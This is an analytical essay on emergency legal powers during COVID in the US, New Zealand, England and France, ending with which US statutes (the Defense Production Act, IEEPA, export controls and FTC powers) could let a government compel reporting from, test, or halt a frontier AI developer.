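The landlords returned to the same judge, who agreed on 13 August that they deserved to win but considered herself bound by the appeals court's earlier decision on the stay. On 20 August the appeals court refused to lift the stay. The Supreme Court lifted it on 26 August, 23 days after the CDC issued the order.

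The delay did help some tenants who were waiting for rental aid. Congress had provided about $46.5 billion, which states and cities had been slow to distribute. *State, local govts disburse $2.3 billion in Aug. rental aid* (Lawder, 2021) reports that they paid out over $2.3 billion in August, up from $1.7 billion in July. The Treasury Department's *More than 510,000 Households Received Emergency Rental Assistance in September* reports that 459,000 households received help in August. At that pace, about $1.7 billion reached some 340,000 households in 23 days. Most of them would have received the money without the order. The order helped those whose landlords would otherwise have evicted them before the money came, but nobody seems to have counted these tenants.

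Rangel, Haas and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Preliminary Analysis* that the CDC's first order helped prevent 1.55 million eviction filings (the court cases that landlords bring to remove tenants) in eleven months. At the same daily rate, the August order would have prevented about 108,000. Both estimates are rough, and state bans and federal relief payments were also keeping filings down in those months.

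The second estimate compares eviction filings before and after the ruling that ended the order. Haas, Rangel and colleagues (2021), in *Preliminary Analysis*, tracked filings in 31 cities and six states with about a quarter of the country's renters. They counted 20.4 per cent more filings in the three months after the ruling than in the three months before. Their figures imply about 39,000 filings in the last month under the order. If filings would have been a fifth higher without the order, it prevented roughly 6,000 over 23 days in these places, or around 24,000 nationwide.

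The lower figure is probably closer, because most of the other protections were still in place after the ruling. Filings never returned to normal that year, peaking in December at 64.6 per cent of the historical average, according to the Eviction Lab (2022), the Princeton group which produced these counts. Both estimates may miss part of the order's benefit, because it let landlords file cases and only barred them from removing the tenant.

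The order's reach also depended on local judges. It protected tenants much less in Tampa, Cincinnati and Indianapolis than in Boston, and in Las Vegas eviction filings ran at 91 per cent of the usual level under the first order.

The August order also weakened the government's legal position. Until then, only one justice had written that the CDC lacked the power to halt evictions. If the earlier order had lapsed in July without a replacement, the case might well have ended there. Instead, the government gave the Court a reason to issue a full opinion on section 361, which others besides landlords later used.

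### The major questions doctrine

The Supreme Court decided *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs.* (2021) by six votes to three. The majority read the examples in the statute's second sentence as a guide to the first. It reasoned that measures such as fumigation and quarantine attack the disease directly, by finding, isolating or destroying it, while halting evictions affects the interstate spread of a virus only if some tenants move, some of those cross a state line, and some of those are infected. The majority also objected that the government could name no limit on the power except the CDC's own view of what was necessary. It asked whether, on the government's reading, the CDC could order companies to give people free computers so that they could work from home.

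They added that the government would lose even if the text were ambiguous. Under the major questions doctrine, Congress must clearly grant a power of such significance, so a plausible reading of the statute is not enough.

In the eviction case, the majority inferred significance from several facts:

- The order covered at least 80 per cent of the country, including between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction.
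- Congress had provided nearly $50 billion in rental aid, which gave a rough idea of what the order cost landlords.
- The relationship between landlord and tenant is normally a matter for state law.
- No regulation under section 361 had come close to this size since 1944.

The doctrine especially restricts emergency powers. Legislators write these powers in general terms because they cannot foresee the emergency, so an official facing something new will be using those terms in a new way. The majority counted both the breadth of the words and the novelty of their use against the CDC. It also cited the steel seizure case to support the point that even a national catastrophe cannot replace missing legal authorisation.

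Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, answered that the phrase "other measures" should be given its plain meaning. The CDC could undoubtedly impose quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a temporary halt to evictions. Health authorities had also limited evictions during the influenza epidemic of 1920, so the Congress of 1944 would have known about such measures. His best argument was that Congress had extended the CDC's order in December 2020, in a law that named section 361 as the order's basis. The majority mentioned the extension but did not explain why it gave it so little weight.

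### Two vaccine rules, decided on the same day

On 5 November 2021 two other federal agencies published rules on COVID vaccination. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work, required employers with at least 100 staff to ensure that workers were either vaccinated or tested weekly and masked. The rule covered about 84 million people. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, required vaccination for staff at the hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities they pay. That rule covered about 10 million people. It allowed medical and religious exemptions but did not let staff choose testing instead.

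A 1970 law lets OSHA issue an emergency standard without the usual public consultation if workers face "grave danger" from harmful agents or "new hazards" and the standard is necessary to protect them. Before the pandemic, OSHA had issued nine such standards. Six were challenged in court, and only one of those survived intact. Ron Klain, Biden's chief of staff, had shared a Twitter message praising the plan as the "ultimate work-around" for requiring vaccination, and the rule's opponents quoted it in court.

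One appeals court suspended the rule the day after OSHA published it, and another reinstated it on 17 December. On 13 January 2022, in *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court blocked the rule by six votes to three. The majority held that OSHA may regulate the dangers of work, but noted that people also catch COVID at home, at school and at sporting events. OSHA could still have written rules for laboratories that handle the virus or for unusually crowded workplaces. The majority again demanded clear authorisation. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two other justices, wrote a separate opinion defending the major questions doctrine by name.

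The statute's wording arguably favored the dissenters. The virus was a new hazard, and workers were exposed to it at work, often for eight hours a day beside people they had not chosen. Nothing in the emergency provision limits it to dangers found only at work.

The Court let the rule for health workers stand the same day, by five votes to four, in *Biden v. Missouri*. The Medicare statute lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services set requirements for hospitals that he finds necessary for the "health and safety" of their patients. The majority held that this power clearly covered stopping staff from infecting patients. The agency had long required hospitals to run infection-control programmes, and states already required many health workers to have other vaccinations. The dissenters said that federal officials had never used these provisions to require a vaccine, and that several of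 the provisions concerned only particular kinds of facility. They wanted clear authorisation here as well.

The two cases are easy to compare because the measure, the emergency, the President and the justices were the same. Seven of the nine justices voted either for both rules or against both, which could support the view that politics drives such rulings. The other two, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, decided both cases by voting for one rule and against the other, because they thought the statutes differed.

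### Masks on planes and trains

The CDC's January 2021 order requiring masks on planes, trains and buses rested on section 361, like the eviction orders. The government argued that masks were a form of "sanitation", or at least one of the "other measures". This argument required much less inference than the one about evictions, because a mask blocks the virus directly and a plane often carries it from one state to another.

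Judge Kathryn Mizelle of the federal district court in Tampa nevertheless vacated the order on 18 April 2022, in *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. Biden*. She read "sanitation" to mean cleaning something, not keeping it clean, and relied heavily on the Supreme Court's eviction opinion. She also found that the CDC should have consulted the public and had not adequately explained its choices. Eleven days later another judge of the same court, Paul Byron, reached the opposite conclusion about the CDC's power.

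Mizelle's ruling ended the order at a time when the government no longer cared enough to defend it urgently. The government appealed but did not ask for a stay, although it had quickly obtained one in the eviction case. The order had only about two weeks left, and many travellers were tired of masks. In 2023 an appeals court set aside the ruling because the dispute was over, without deciding which judge was right.

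### Michigan's governor loses a power

State courts could go further and strike down the emergency law itself. In Michigan, a 1976 law let the governor declare an emergency for 28 days and extend it only with the legislature's consent. In 2020 the legislature agreed to an extension only until 30 April. Governor Gretchen Whitmer then relied on a 1945 law that set no time limit and allowed her to issue "reasonable orders" to protect life and property.

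On 2 October 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Governor Gretchen Whitmer's emergency powers under a 1976 law had ended on 30 April. By four votes to three, the court also held a 1945 emergency powers law unconstitutional because it gave the governor legislative power with almost no guidance on how to use it.

Three days later the director of the state health department reimposed many of the restrictions, including rules on masks and gatherings, under a public health law that dated from the aftermath of the 1918 influenza. Because the state had this other statute, the ruling took away the governor's power but changed daily life in Michigan much less than one would expect from the headlines.

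Michigan's case also complicates the advice to write broad powers in advance. The 1945 law authorised emergency orders in very plain terms, and the court struck it down because the power it granted was so broad. A federal agency can also lose because the statute it relies on is worded too generally to show what Congress intended. Federal courts could in theory strike down a statute for granting too broad a power, as Michigan's court did, but the U.S. Supreme Court has not done so since 1935.

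### How long each order lasted

| Order | Issued | Ended | Days in force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First CDC eviction order, with extensions | 4 September 2020 | 31 July 2021 | 330 | It expired |
| Second CDC eviction order | 3 August 2021 | 26 August 2021 | 23 | Supreme Court ruling |
| Masks on public transport | 29 January 2021, effective 1 February | 18 April 2022 | 441 | Ruling by one district judge |
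| OSHA vaccine-or-test rule | 5 November 2021 | 13 January 2022 | 28, not counting 41 days under a stay | Supreme Court ruling |
| Vaccination of health workers | 5 November 2021 | 4 August 2023 | 637, though courts blocked it in about half the states at first | The agency withdrew it |
| Michigan emergency orders under the 1945 law | 30 April 2020 | 2 October 2020 | 155 | Michigan Supreme Court ruling |

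The theory that section 361 covers evictions lasted 356 days, from the first order to the Supreme Court's ruling. It was the only legal basis for halting evictions on 322 of those days. The rest were a three-day gap and the month for which Congress itself had extended the order. The mask theory lasted 441 days, and Whitmer's use of the 1945 law lasted 155. OSHA's theory lasted 69 days but had almost no practical effect, because OSHA had promised not to penalise any employer before 10 January, three days before the Court blocked the rule.

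The orders based on the three legal theories that lasted longest took effect almost immediately, unlike OSHA's, so the government benefited from them while the courts deliberated. They were also issued earlier in the pandemic, when judges were probably more reluctant to interfere.

### Court orders after *Trump v. CASA*

A single judge in Tampa had ended the mask order for the whole country. In June 2025 the Supreme Court restricted one way judges can block a policy nationwide, the universal injunction. Several district judges had used such injunctions to block President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. In *Trump v. CASA*, the Court held by six votes to three that universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave the federal courts in 1789. A judge may fully protect the people who sued, but generally may not forbid the government to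 enforce a policy against everyone else.

This matters less for agency orders because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions, requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. Many judges understand this to mean cancelling it for everyone. The judges in the eviction and mask cases did so, and *CASA* expressly left open whether courts may. In the OSHA case, the court stayed the rule itself. Of the pandemic orders described here, only the one on health workers was subject to a universal injunction, which a judge in Louisiana issued in November 2021. About two weeks later, an appeals court narrowed that injunction to the states that had sued.

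Orders that the President issues personally are harder to block, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to him. Opponents must ask for an injunction against the officials who carry out the order, and since *CASA* such an injunction usually protects only the people who sued. Opponents can still bring a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge in New Hampshire provisionally approved a class of affected children within two weeks of *CASA* and blocked the citizenship order for all of them. So a court can still stop a presidential order nationwide, but the plaintiffs must first get a class approved, and until then the government can keep enforcing the order against people who did not sue.

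The decision changes very little when the government directs an order at one company, because that company can sue and needs only an injunction that protects itself.

### Whether unwilling targets doom a stretched power

The bailouts and the pandemic orders suggest that governments can get away with stretching a power to give money but not a power to command. Most of the legal theories behind the pandemic orders fit this pattern, since they eventually lost in at least one court. The vaccine rule for health workers does not fit, because it outlasted every other order in the table even though it required medical treatment of people who in some cases preferred to lose their jobs, and about half the states sued to stop it.

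Part of the explanation is that the agency was attaching a condition to federal payments. A hospital that objected could, in principle, stop accepting Medicare and Medicaid patients. Few could survive this, so most had little real choice, but the government has more freedom to set terms for its own payments than to regulate organisations it does not fund. Major health-care organisations also supported the rule, so the institutions it covered were less hostile to it than the states that sued.

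The statute probably mattered more. A power to protect patients' health and safety directly covers a rule against infecting patients, so it may be wrong to say the government stretched that power, even though nobody had used it for vaccines before. The dissenters thought the government had stretched it, and they were one vote short of a majority. The case shows fairly well that people will sue over a rule they don't want to follow, but that their opposition doesn't determine whether they win.

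A ruling against the government may also come too late to matter. A government that needs people to refrain from something for three weeks can sometimes achieve this with an order that its own lawyers expect to lose in court, as Biden did, but it cannot count on having that long. A court stayed OSHA's rule after one day, and the CDC's order lasted 23 days in August only because a stay from an earlier round of the case was still in place.

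Later rulings have also given agency lawyers a much stronger reason to refuse a proposal like the August order. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power plants, the Court used the name "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion for the first time and cited the eviction and OSHA rulings as examples. The justices argued over the doctrine again in their ruling on tariffs under IEEPA.

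## Lockdowns ordered before the legal powers were in place

In March 2020 New Zealand and Britain told people to stay at home days before any legal order required it. The CDC, by contrast, published an order before landlords had to obey it. France also issued a decree first, but for a week its main legal basis was a theory that French judges had developed during the First World War.

| Country | Instruction to stay at home took effect | Legal order to stay at home took effect | Later steps |
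|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 25 March 2020, 11.59 p.m. | 3 April, 6 p.m. | New statute on 13 May; court ruling on 19 August |
| England | 23 March, evening | 26 March, 1 p.m. | Parliament approved the rules some weeks later; appeal ruling on 1 December |
| France | 17 March, noon | 17 March, noon | New statute on 23 March |

### New Zealand's nine days

On Monday 23 March, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced that New Zealand would go into lockdown late on Wednesday. The necessary powers belonged to Ashley Bloomfield, the Director-General of Health. Section 70 of the Health Act 1956 let him close premises and forbid gatherings, and separately let him require people to be isolated or quarantined. On Wednesday he used only the power over premises and gatherings. His order closed all non-essential businesses, but he did not order people to stay at home until 3 April.

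Until then, no legal restriction stopped people from visiting each other's homes, as the New Zealand Law Society's *Case testing the legal basis for New Zealand’s COVID-19 response is heard* points out, but the government had told them they could not. An alert sent to mobile phones on the first evening read, "Where you stay tonight is where YOU MUST stay from now on." By 30 March the police had arrested three people for persistent breaches, though they released two without charge.

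Andrew Borrowdale, a lawyer, challenged New Zealand's lockdown in *Borrowdale v Director-General of Health* (2020). Three High Court judges first had to decide whether the government's announcements were commands. The government's lawyers argued that they were guidance, which people had followed voluntarily. The judges disagreed, because ministers and officials had repeatedly said "must" and had threatened arrest. They also held that a threat can restrict freedom before the police enforce it. If a government forbade churchgoing, they reasoned, it would limit religious freedom even before it arrested a worshipper.

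New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act allows only limits on rights that are "prescribed by law", so the government needed a legal source for its commands. Its lawyers argued that the announcements were an exercise of Bloomfield's power to isolate people, since the Health Act did not require a written order. This was a better argument, but the facts did not support it. Bloomfield had only "urged" and "encouraged" people to comply, and on 27 March he had described his use of section 70 as covering premises and gatherings. The judges held that an official must be unequivocal when using a power backed by criminal penalties, and that the Prime Minister could not use it on Bloomfield's behalf at a press conference.

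Borrowdale won on this point alone. The judges upheld all three of Bloomfield's written orders, including the one that confined the whole country, so the unlawful period ran only from 26 March to 3 April. Borrowdale had asked for a declaration, which states the legal position but orders nobody to do anything. The government's lawyers wanted the judges to refuse it, and the judges found the question "finely balanced". The restrictions had been reasonable, Bloomfield could have imposed them lawfully at any time, and he had corrected the problem months earlier. The judges granted the declaration because people ought to be able to find out what the law forbids, and they thought courts had a particular duty to insist on this in an emergency. A stronger remedy would have achieved little, because the announcements had no legal force to cancel and the written orders were lawful. Attorney-General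 David Parker said the government expected no consequences from the ruling, RNZ (2020) reported.

The missing order therefore did not prevent the lockdown. Bloomfield also had a legal power that would have covered the instruction, but he did not use it in time. He said in evidence that getting the lockdown in place had been the priority, and "Some things would have to get sorted out later." The judges contrasted this with a 1976 case in which Prime Minister Robert Muldoon had announced that employers could stop making pension contributions that a statute still required. Only Parliament could have made that announcement lawful.

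### England's three days and the choice between two Acts

Boris Johnson announced the British lockdown on television on the evening of 23 March. Public Health England published guidance on the rules the same day, but guidance could not create an offence. The Health Secretary made the regulations for England at 1 p.m. on 26 March. They made it an offence to leave home without a reasonable excuse, closed most shops and banned most public gatherings of more than two people. The gap between the announcement and the regulations is now largely forgotten, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* dates the "mandatory lockdown" from 23 March.

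English schools closed without any order. On 18 March the government asked them to stop teaching most children on their premises, and they did. Because this was only a request, the closure was harder to challenge in court. When a parent later claimed that it had breached her son's right to education, the judge refused to let the claim proceed because no minister had legally required any school to close. In New Zealand, by contrast, a court could rule on the government's announcements because the police had backed them with threats.

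Ministers made the March regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had amended in 2008. They could probably have instead used the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general emergency law. Lawyers argued about this choice throughout the pandemic, according to Solicitors Journal's *Public health emergency powers and the rule of law*, mainly because the two Acts give Parliament different roles.

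Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and Parliament has to meet if it is away. Under the 1984 Act, a minister who declares the matter urgent can make regulations first but must obtain approval within 28 days, not counting any period of more than four days when Parliament is away. obiterj (2025), a British legal blog, notes that ministers used the 1984 power while Parliament was not meeting and continued to use it after Parliament could meet again.

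The 2004 Act was also harder to choose because ministers may use it only if existing legislation might not be effective enough, if relying on that legislation would risk serious delay, or if they cannot find out in time whether they can rely on it. A minister confident about the 1984 Act would have struggled to meet this condition. But serious legal doubt about the 1984 Act could have met it, so there was a lawful way to order a lockdown in England even if the critics were right about the older law.

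### Whether the 1984 Act reached everyone

The businessman Simon Dolan and two other claimants argued that the 1984 Act did not let a minister confine the whole population. The Act lets magistrates impose restrictions on an infected person or a group of people, including limits on where they go and whom they meet. It also lets ministers make regulations imposing "special restrictions", which it defines as the restrictions a magistrate can impose. Dolan's lawyers argued that ministers, like magistrates, could therefore restrict only particular people or groups. They also relied on the principle that courts should not read general words in a statute as overriding fundamental rights, because Parliament may not have noticed how far the words reach.

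Burnett, King and Singh (2020), in *R (Dolan and others) v SSHSC and another*, rejected this reading for the Court of Appeal. Their answer had several parts:

- The main power lets a minister make regulations to prevent, control or respond to the spread of infection, and its words "could not be broader".
- The narrower provisions that Dolan relied on are introduced by the words "include in particular", so they are examples and do not limit the main power.
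- If ministers could act only where a magistrate could, they would not have needed a power of their own.
- Parliament had amended the Act in 2008 to prepare for an epidemic like SARS, and a power limited to individuals and groups would have been useless for that purpose.

On fundamental rights, the judges said Parliament had plainly considered restrictions on movement and contact, because the Act listed them. The only question was how many people a minister could apply them to. The judges also held that ministers could use the 1984 Act whether or not the 2004 Act was available.

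The weakest part of this reasoning concerns quarantine. The Act expressly forbids ministers to impose isolation or quarantine directly by regulation. Burnett and his fellow judges inferred from this that ministers could impose the restrictions Parliament had not excluded. But an order to stay at home looks rather like isolation, even with exceptions for shopping, exercise and work. In New Zealand, Bloomfield had the power to isolate or quarantine people, and his order used those words for the lockdown. In England, the same kind of measure had to count as a restriction on movement to be lawful. The legal scholars Yap and Jin criticise the court's reasoning in their paper *R (Dolan) v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*, but the Supreme Court refused permission to appeal.

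The English judges treated the broad wording as a reason to uphold the lockdown, whereas the American Supreme Court counted broad wording against the CDC. The English ruling came eight months after the regulations began and five months after ministers had replaced them. Dolan was partly responsible for the delay, because he did not file his claim until 21 May. The court said the case had called for "very quick action" and doubted that he had been prompt enough. It decided the question anyway because ministers were still using the same power, and because people prosecuted under the regulations could have raised the same question in their defence.

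### France's week on exceptional circumstances

The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2020-260 du 16 mars 2020* (2020) banned people in France from leaving home until 31 March, except for listed reasons. It cited urgency, the "exceptional circumstances" of the epidemic, and an article of the public health code that let the health minister take proportionate measures against a serious threat to health. But the Prime Minister, not the health minister, issued the decree, and the article did not mention confining a whole population. The reference to exceptional circumstances was meant to supply the legal power missing from the code.

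The theory of exceptional circumstances comes from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises the government on bills. In the *Heyriès* case of 1918, it upheld a wartime decree that had suspended civil servants' statutory right to see their files before being disciplined. The theory may allow officials to depart from the ordinary rules on who can act and how, as far as a grave crisis requires, but judges can still review what they did. It is close to the inherent emergency power that Truman claimed unsuccessfully in the steel case.

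The first challenge to the decree came from a doctors' union, which thought it too weak and asked for a stricter lockdown. The national medical council supported the union in the case, which the Conseil d'État (2020) decided on 22 March. The judge accepted that a Prime Minister may issue policing measures for the whole country in exceptional circumstances. He did not order a total lockdown, but he told ministers to clarify, re-examine or assess parts of the decree, according to a digest by the Conseil d'État (2020).

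By then the government had already gone to Parliament. It said in its bill's explanatory statement, published by the Sénat, that the crisis had shown the need for stronger executive powers in a "reinforced" legal framework. It had also postponed by decree the second round of the municipal elections, due on 22 March. The Conseil d'État accepted the postponement in its opinion on the bill, but said that only exceptional cases and compelling reasons could justify it. The law of 23 March then declared a state of health emergency for two months from the following day, as a later ruling by the Conseil d'État (2020) sets out. A second decree, the Premier ministre's *Décret n° 2020-293 du 23 mars 2020* (2020), put the confinement under the new law.

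The lack of a specific statute did not delay the French lockdown, which supports Posner and Vermeule. But the government asked for one within days, although no court had told it to. It probably did not want to rely on a judge-made theory for months, particularly for criminal penalties. Bruno Lasserre, who headed the Conseil d'État at the time, also calls exceptional powers problematic, even when they are justified, in *Le Conseil d'État face à la crise sanitaire du Covid-19*.

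### Why people obeyed first

Most people complied before a court or legislature had examined the legal basis, and many seem to have followed the announcement more closely than the rules. Hallett (2025), in *Key themes, lessons and recommendations*, the second volume of the British inquiry's report on political decisions, cites polling in which 94 per cent of the public had seen and clearly understood the "Stay Home" message. The rules allowed construction work to continue, yet the Treasury found that 56 per cent of the construction workforce was not working by May. Hallett treats this figure as a sign of overcompliance, though some sites may have closed for lack of materials or customers.

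Fear of the virus gave people a reason to stay at home, so their compliance does not show that an announcement works as well as a law. A lockdown can also succeed even if a few people ignore it. During the nine days when New Zealand had no legal order to stay at home, prosecutors brought only 25 charges under the health and civil defence Acts, and the judges did not know how many, if any, concerned leaving home.

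Each person also had little reason to sue over a few days at home. By the time judges heard Borrowdale and Dolan, both governments had issued proper orders. Those orders did not make the earlier days of lockdown lawful, but by then their lawfulness hardly mattered to either government.

### One unwilling company

A government that tried this on a single company would lose most of these advantages. If it wanted a frontier developer to halt a training run, one refusal would defeat the plan. The company's lawyers would ask which statute applied, and the halt might cost the company a great deal of money each day. It could also sue at once, as the steel companies did.

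An announcement could still work if a valid legal power backed it. New Zealand's police had suggested that a medical officer could issue an order to anyone who refused to stay at home, and the police could then enforce it. The judges thought this was a poor way to control a whole country, because each person would need a separate order. Against one company, a single order would be enough, and officials could prepare it before the announcement. A company that knew this might well stop before receiving the order. New Zealand's government did not rely on persuasion to close businesses, because Bloomfield's closure order was in force from the first minute of the lockdown.

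Without such a power, an announcement might still persuade a company to stop for a few days if it feared for its reputation or its government contracts. It would be less likely to work if stopping let a competitor get ahead, or if the government needed the halt to last for months. Even a willing company might ask for a written order, because a valid order may excuse it from contracts with its customers, which a minister's request does not. If no statute allowed the order, a French government could try to rely on exceptional circumstances. An American President who tried something similar would have to explain why the steel case did not apply.

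## What existing American law allows against an AI developer

Congress has passed no law that lets a federal official order a frontier developer to stop work. A President who wanted to do this in an emergency would have to rely on statutes written for wartime production, foreign sanctions, radio stations or consumer fraud. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws already gave him the power to rein in AI threats. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued in May that a President probably could not even make developers submit their models for government testing. Each claim may be right about some government actions, because a statute that lets officials demand a report does not necessarily let them shut down a data centre.

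### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Act during the Korean War to make industry serve the "national defense", and three of its original seven titles are still in force. Congress has widened the definition of "national defense" several times, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI. Under current government guidance, the Act's main powers can be used against cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism.

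Title I lets the President require companies to accept defence contracts and to perform them before their other work. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding who may have them and on what conditions. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime, though the Act's own maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A company that obeys is protected from claims by its other customers, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

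Title III lets the government pay for production through purchases, loans and guarantees. Trump used it on 22 October 2026 to allow federal support for oil production and refining, as Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) records. Title VII contains supporting provisions, including ones that let the government collect information and let competitors cooperate without breaking antitrust law.

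The best-known recent order under Title I came early in the pandemic, on 27 March 2020, when Trump told his health secretary to require General Motors to accept federal contracts for ventilators and give them priority. The following month the health department ordered 30,000 ventilators for $489 million, with delivery by the end of August. General Motors did not normally make ventilators, but it had already begun preparing to build them with a small manufacturer, Ventec, and it did not challenge the order. The case therefore seems a weak precedent for forcing a company to make something new.

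Congress has to keep renewing the Act. In February 2026 the latest extension ran to the end of September (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). By mid-September Phillips reported that it would expire in December. The likely reason is a stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September, which extended various expiring authorities to 11 December (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). On 3 December Congress was still negotiating a year-end package to follow it (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). So the Act appears to be in force in early December 2026, with about a week left unless Congress acts. If it lapses, the government will lose the powers to give orders, fund production and collect information, but the provision on cooperation between competitors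 is permanent and will remain.

### Obtaining information

The government's legal position is strongest when it only wants to know what a developer is doing. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer the Act. The Commerce Department had mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. Its last survey of the AI industry was in 1994.

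In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the Act in Executive Order 14110 to require continuing reports from developers of the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers had to report three things: their training activities and how they secured them, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The weights are the numbers that make a model work, so anyone who copies them has the model. By late January 2024 the Commerce Department was demanding these reports. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring them every quarter, but it never finished the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

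Critics argued that the Act dealt with production and did not allow restrictions, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI considered both arguments legally dubious. The first is certainly weak against a reporting requirement, which restricts very little. But the memorandum also noted that earlier surveys had recorded an industry's condition at a single time, whereas Biden wanted indefinite reporting in peacetime. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush had warned that even peacetime surveys under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners. No court ruled on Biden's requirement before it ended, so its legality remains unsettled.

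If the Act lapsed, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, could still demand confidential business information for an industry study without alleging any wrongdoing. Such studies usually take far too long for an emergency. Developers can also share information voluntarily. A 2015 law protects companies from liability when they share data on cyber threats with the government and each other. It lapsed twice within a year and now also runs only into December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

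### Requiring tests

Officials can probably use section 705 to obtain the results of tests that a developer has already run, but the section does not clearly let them order new tests or make the developer hand over the model. Ball and Frazier describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help to administer the rest of the Act, and doubt that Congress meant it to support compulsory vetting of models. Because the section allows officials to inspect a company's records and property, a bold government lawyer might argue that a model on a server is property open to inspection, but running thousands of experiments on a model goes far beyond looking through a company's books.

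The government is on safer legal ground when it requires tests as a customer. The Procurement Act lets the President set policies for federal purchasing, and courts generally accept a contract condition if it has a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient buying. LawAI thinks courts would probably uphold a safety condition in every federal AI contract. The government might also forbid its contractors to deal with developers that refuse the tests, which would reach developers that don't sell to the government. But a developer could escape a contract condition by giving up government work. Contract terms also take time to write, so this approach would work better before an emergency than during one.

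In practice, the Trump administration has asked AI developers to cooperate rather than ordering them to. Its June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*). The arrangement that followed has come to look less voluntary, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes it as de facto licensing under a framework that the government had not published by mid-October.

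### Taking priority on computing power

A government fighting a cyberattack might suddenly need a great deal of computing power, perhaps to run its own models in defence. Title I suits this need very well. Rozenshtein calls priority orders the Act's "workhorse" and notes that the government regularly uses them to buy software and computing services. A cloud company that received one would have to serve the government before its other customers. The Act's regulations have two ranks of priority order, DO and DX, and DX orders go ahead of DO orders.

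Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. A developer that owns its data centres and never rents them out could argue that it does not supply computing time. If that argument succeeded, the government would have to override the regulation or order computing time from a cloud company.

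The government could also use this power indirectly to slow a training run on rented machines, by ordering so much of a cloud company's capacity that the developer might have nothing left to train with. It would have to pay for that capacity and would need some defence work for the machines to do. A court that thought the order was a pretext would probably be unsympathetic.

### Stopping a release

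Most of the laws that could block a release concern foreigners. The most practical is export-control law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied it to an Anthropic model so broadly that Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, calls the result a de facto ban. But export controls generally do not cover software that its owner has published without restriction, so they are weaker against a developer that publishes its model weights openly.

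IEEPA, the 1977 sanctions law, lets the President block, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The President must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. Presidents have found this easy, and by 2024 they had invoked IEEPA in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act. LawAI suggests that the President could use IEEPA to make American developers pass a safety evaluation before selling AI subscriptions abroad. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on IEEPA for a proposed rule requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report training runs that could produce dangerous models.

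The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. Trump had used the Act to impose tariffs on imports from most countries. The Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, because a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, although Rozenshtein presents the ruling as an application of it. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

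The President may still be able to block a model under IEEPA despite the ruling. The Act lists prohibition among its powers but never mentions tariffs, and the Court did not question the President's power to prohibit foreign transactions. The main difficulty is that a release to American customers may not involve any foreigner. The Act also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok partly because of these exemptions. A developer would surely argue that they cover a chatbot's answers, and perhaps the model's weights too.

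For a domestic release, the government could turn to the FTC, which may sue over "unfair or deceptive" practices, including those that are likely to cause harm but have not yet done so. The FTC has reached settlements that made companies delete models built on illegally collected data. To call a release unfair, it would have to show that the model was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that other benefits did not outweigh it. This test suits a product that cheats its users much better than one that might help a stranger make a weapon. If the developer refused to wait, the FTC would also need a court to act quickly.

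### Stopping a training run

Title I is the obvious place to look for a power to halt training, but it is poorly suited to this because it lets the government compel work, not stop it. A priority order requires a company to fill the government's order first, after which it may return to its other work. A compelled contract likewise requires a company to supply a product or service. LawAI considers a workaround in which the government orders a developer that fails safety requirements to prioritize work other than dangerous models, but calls this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

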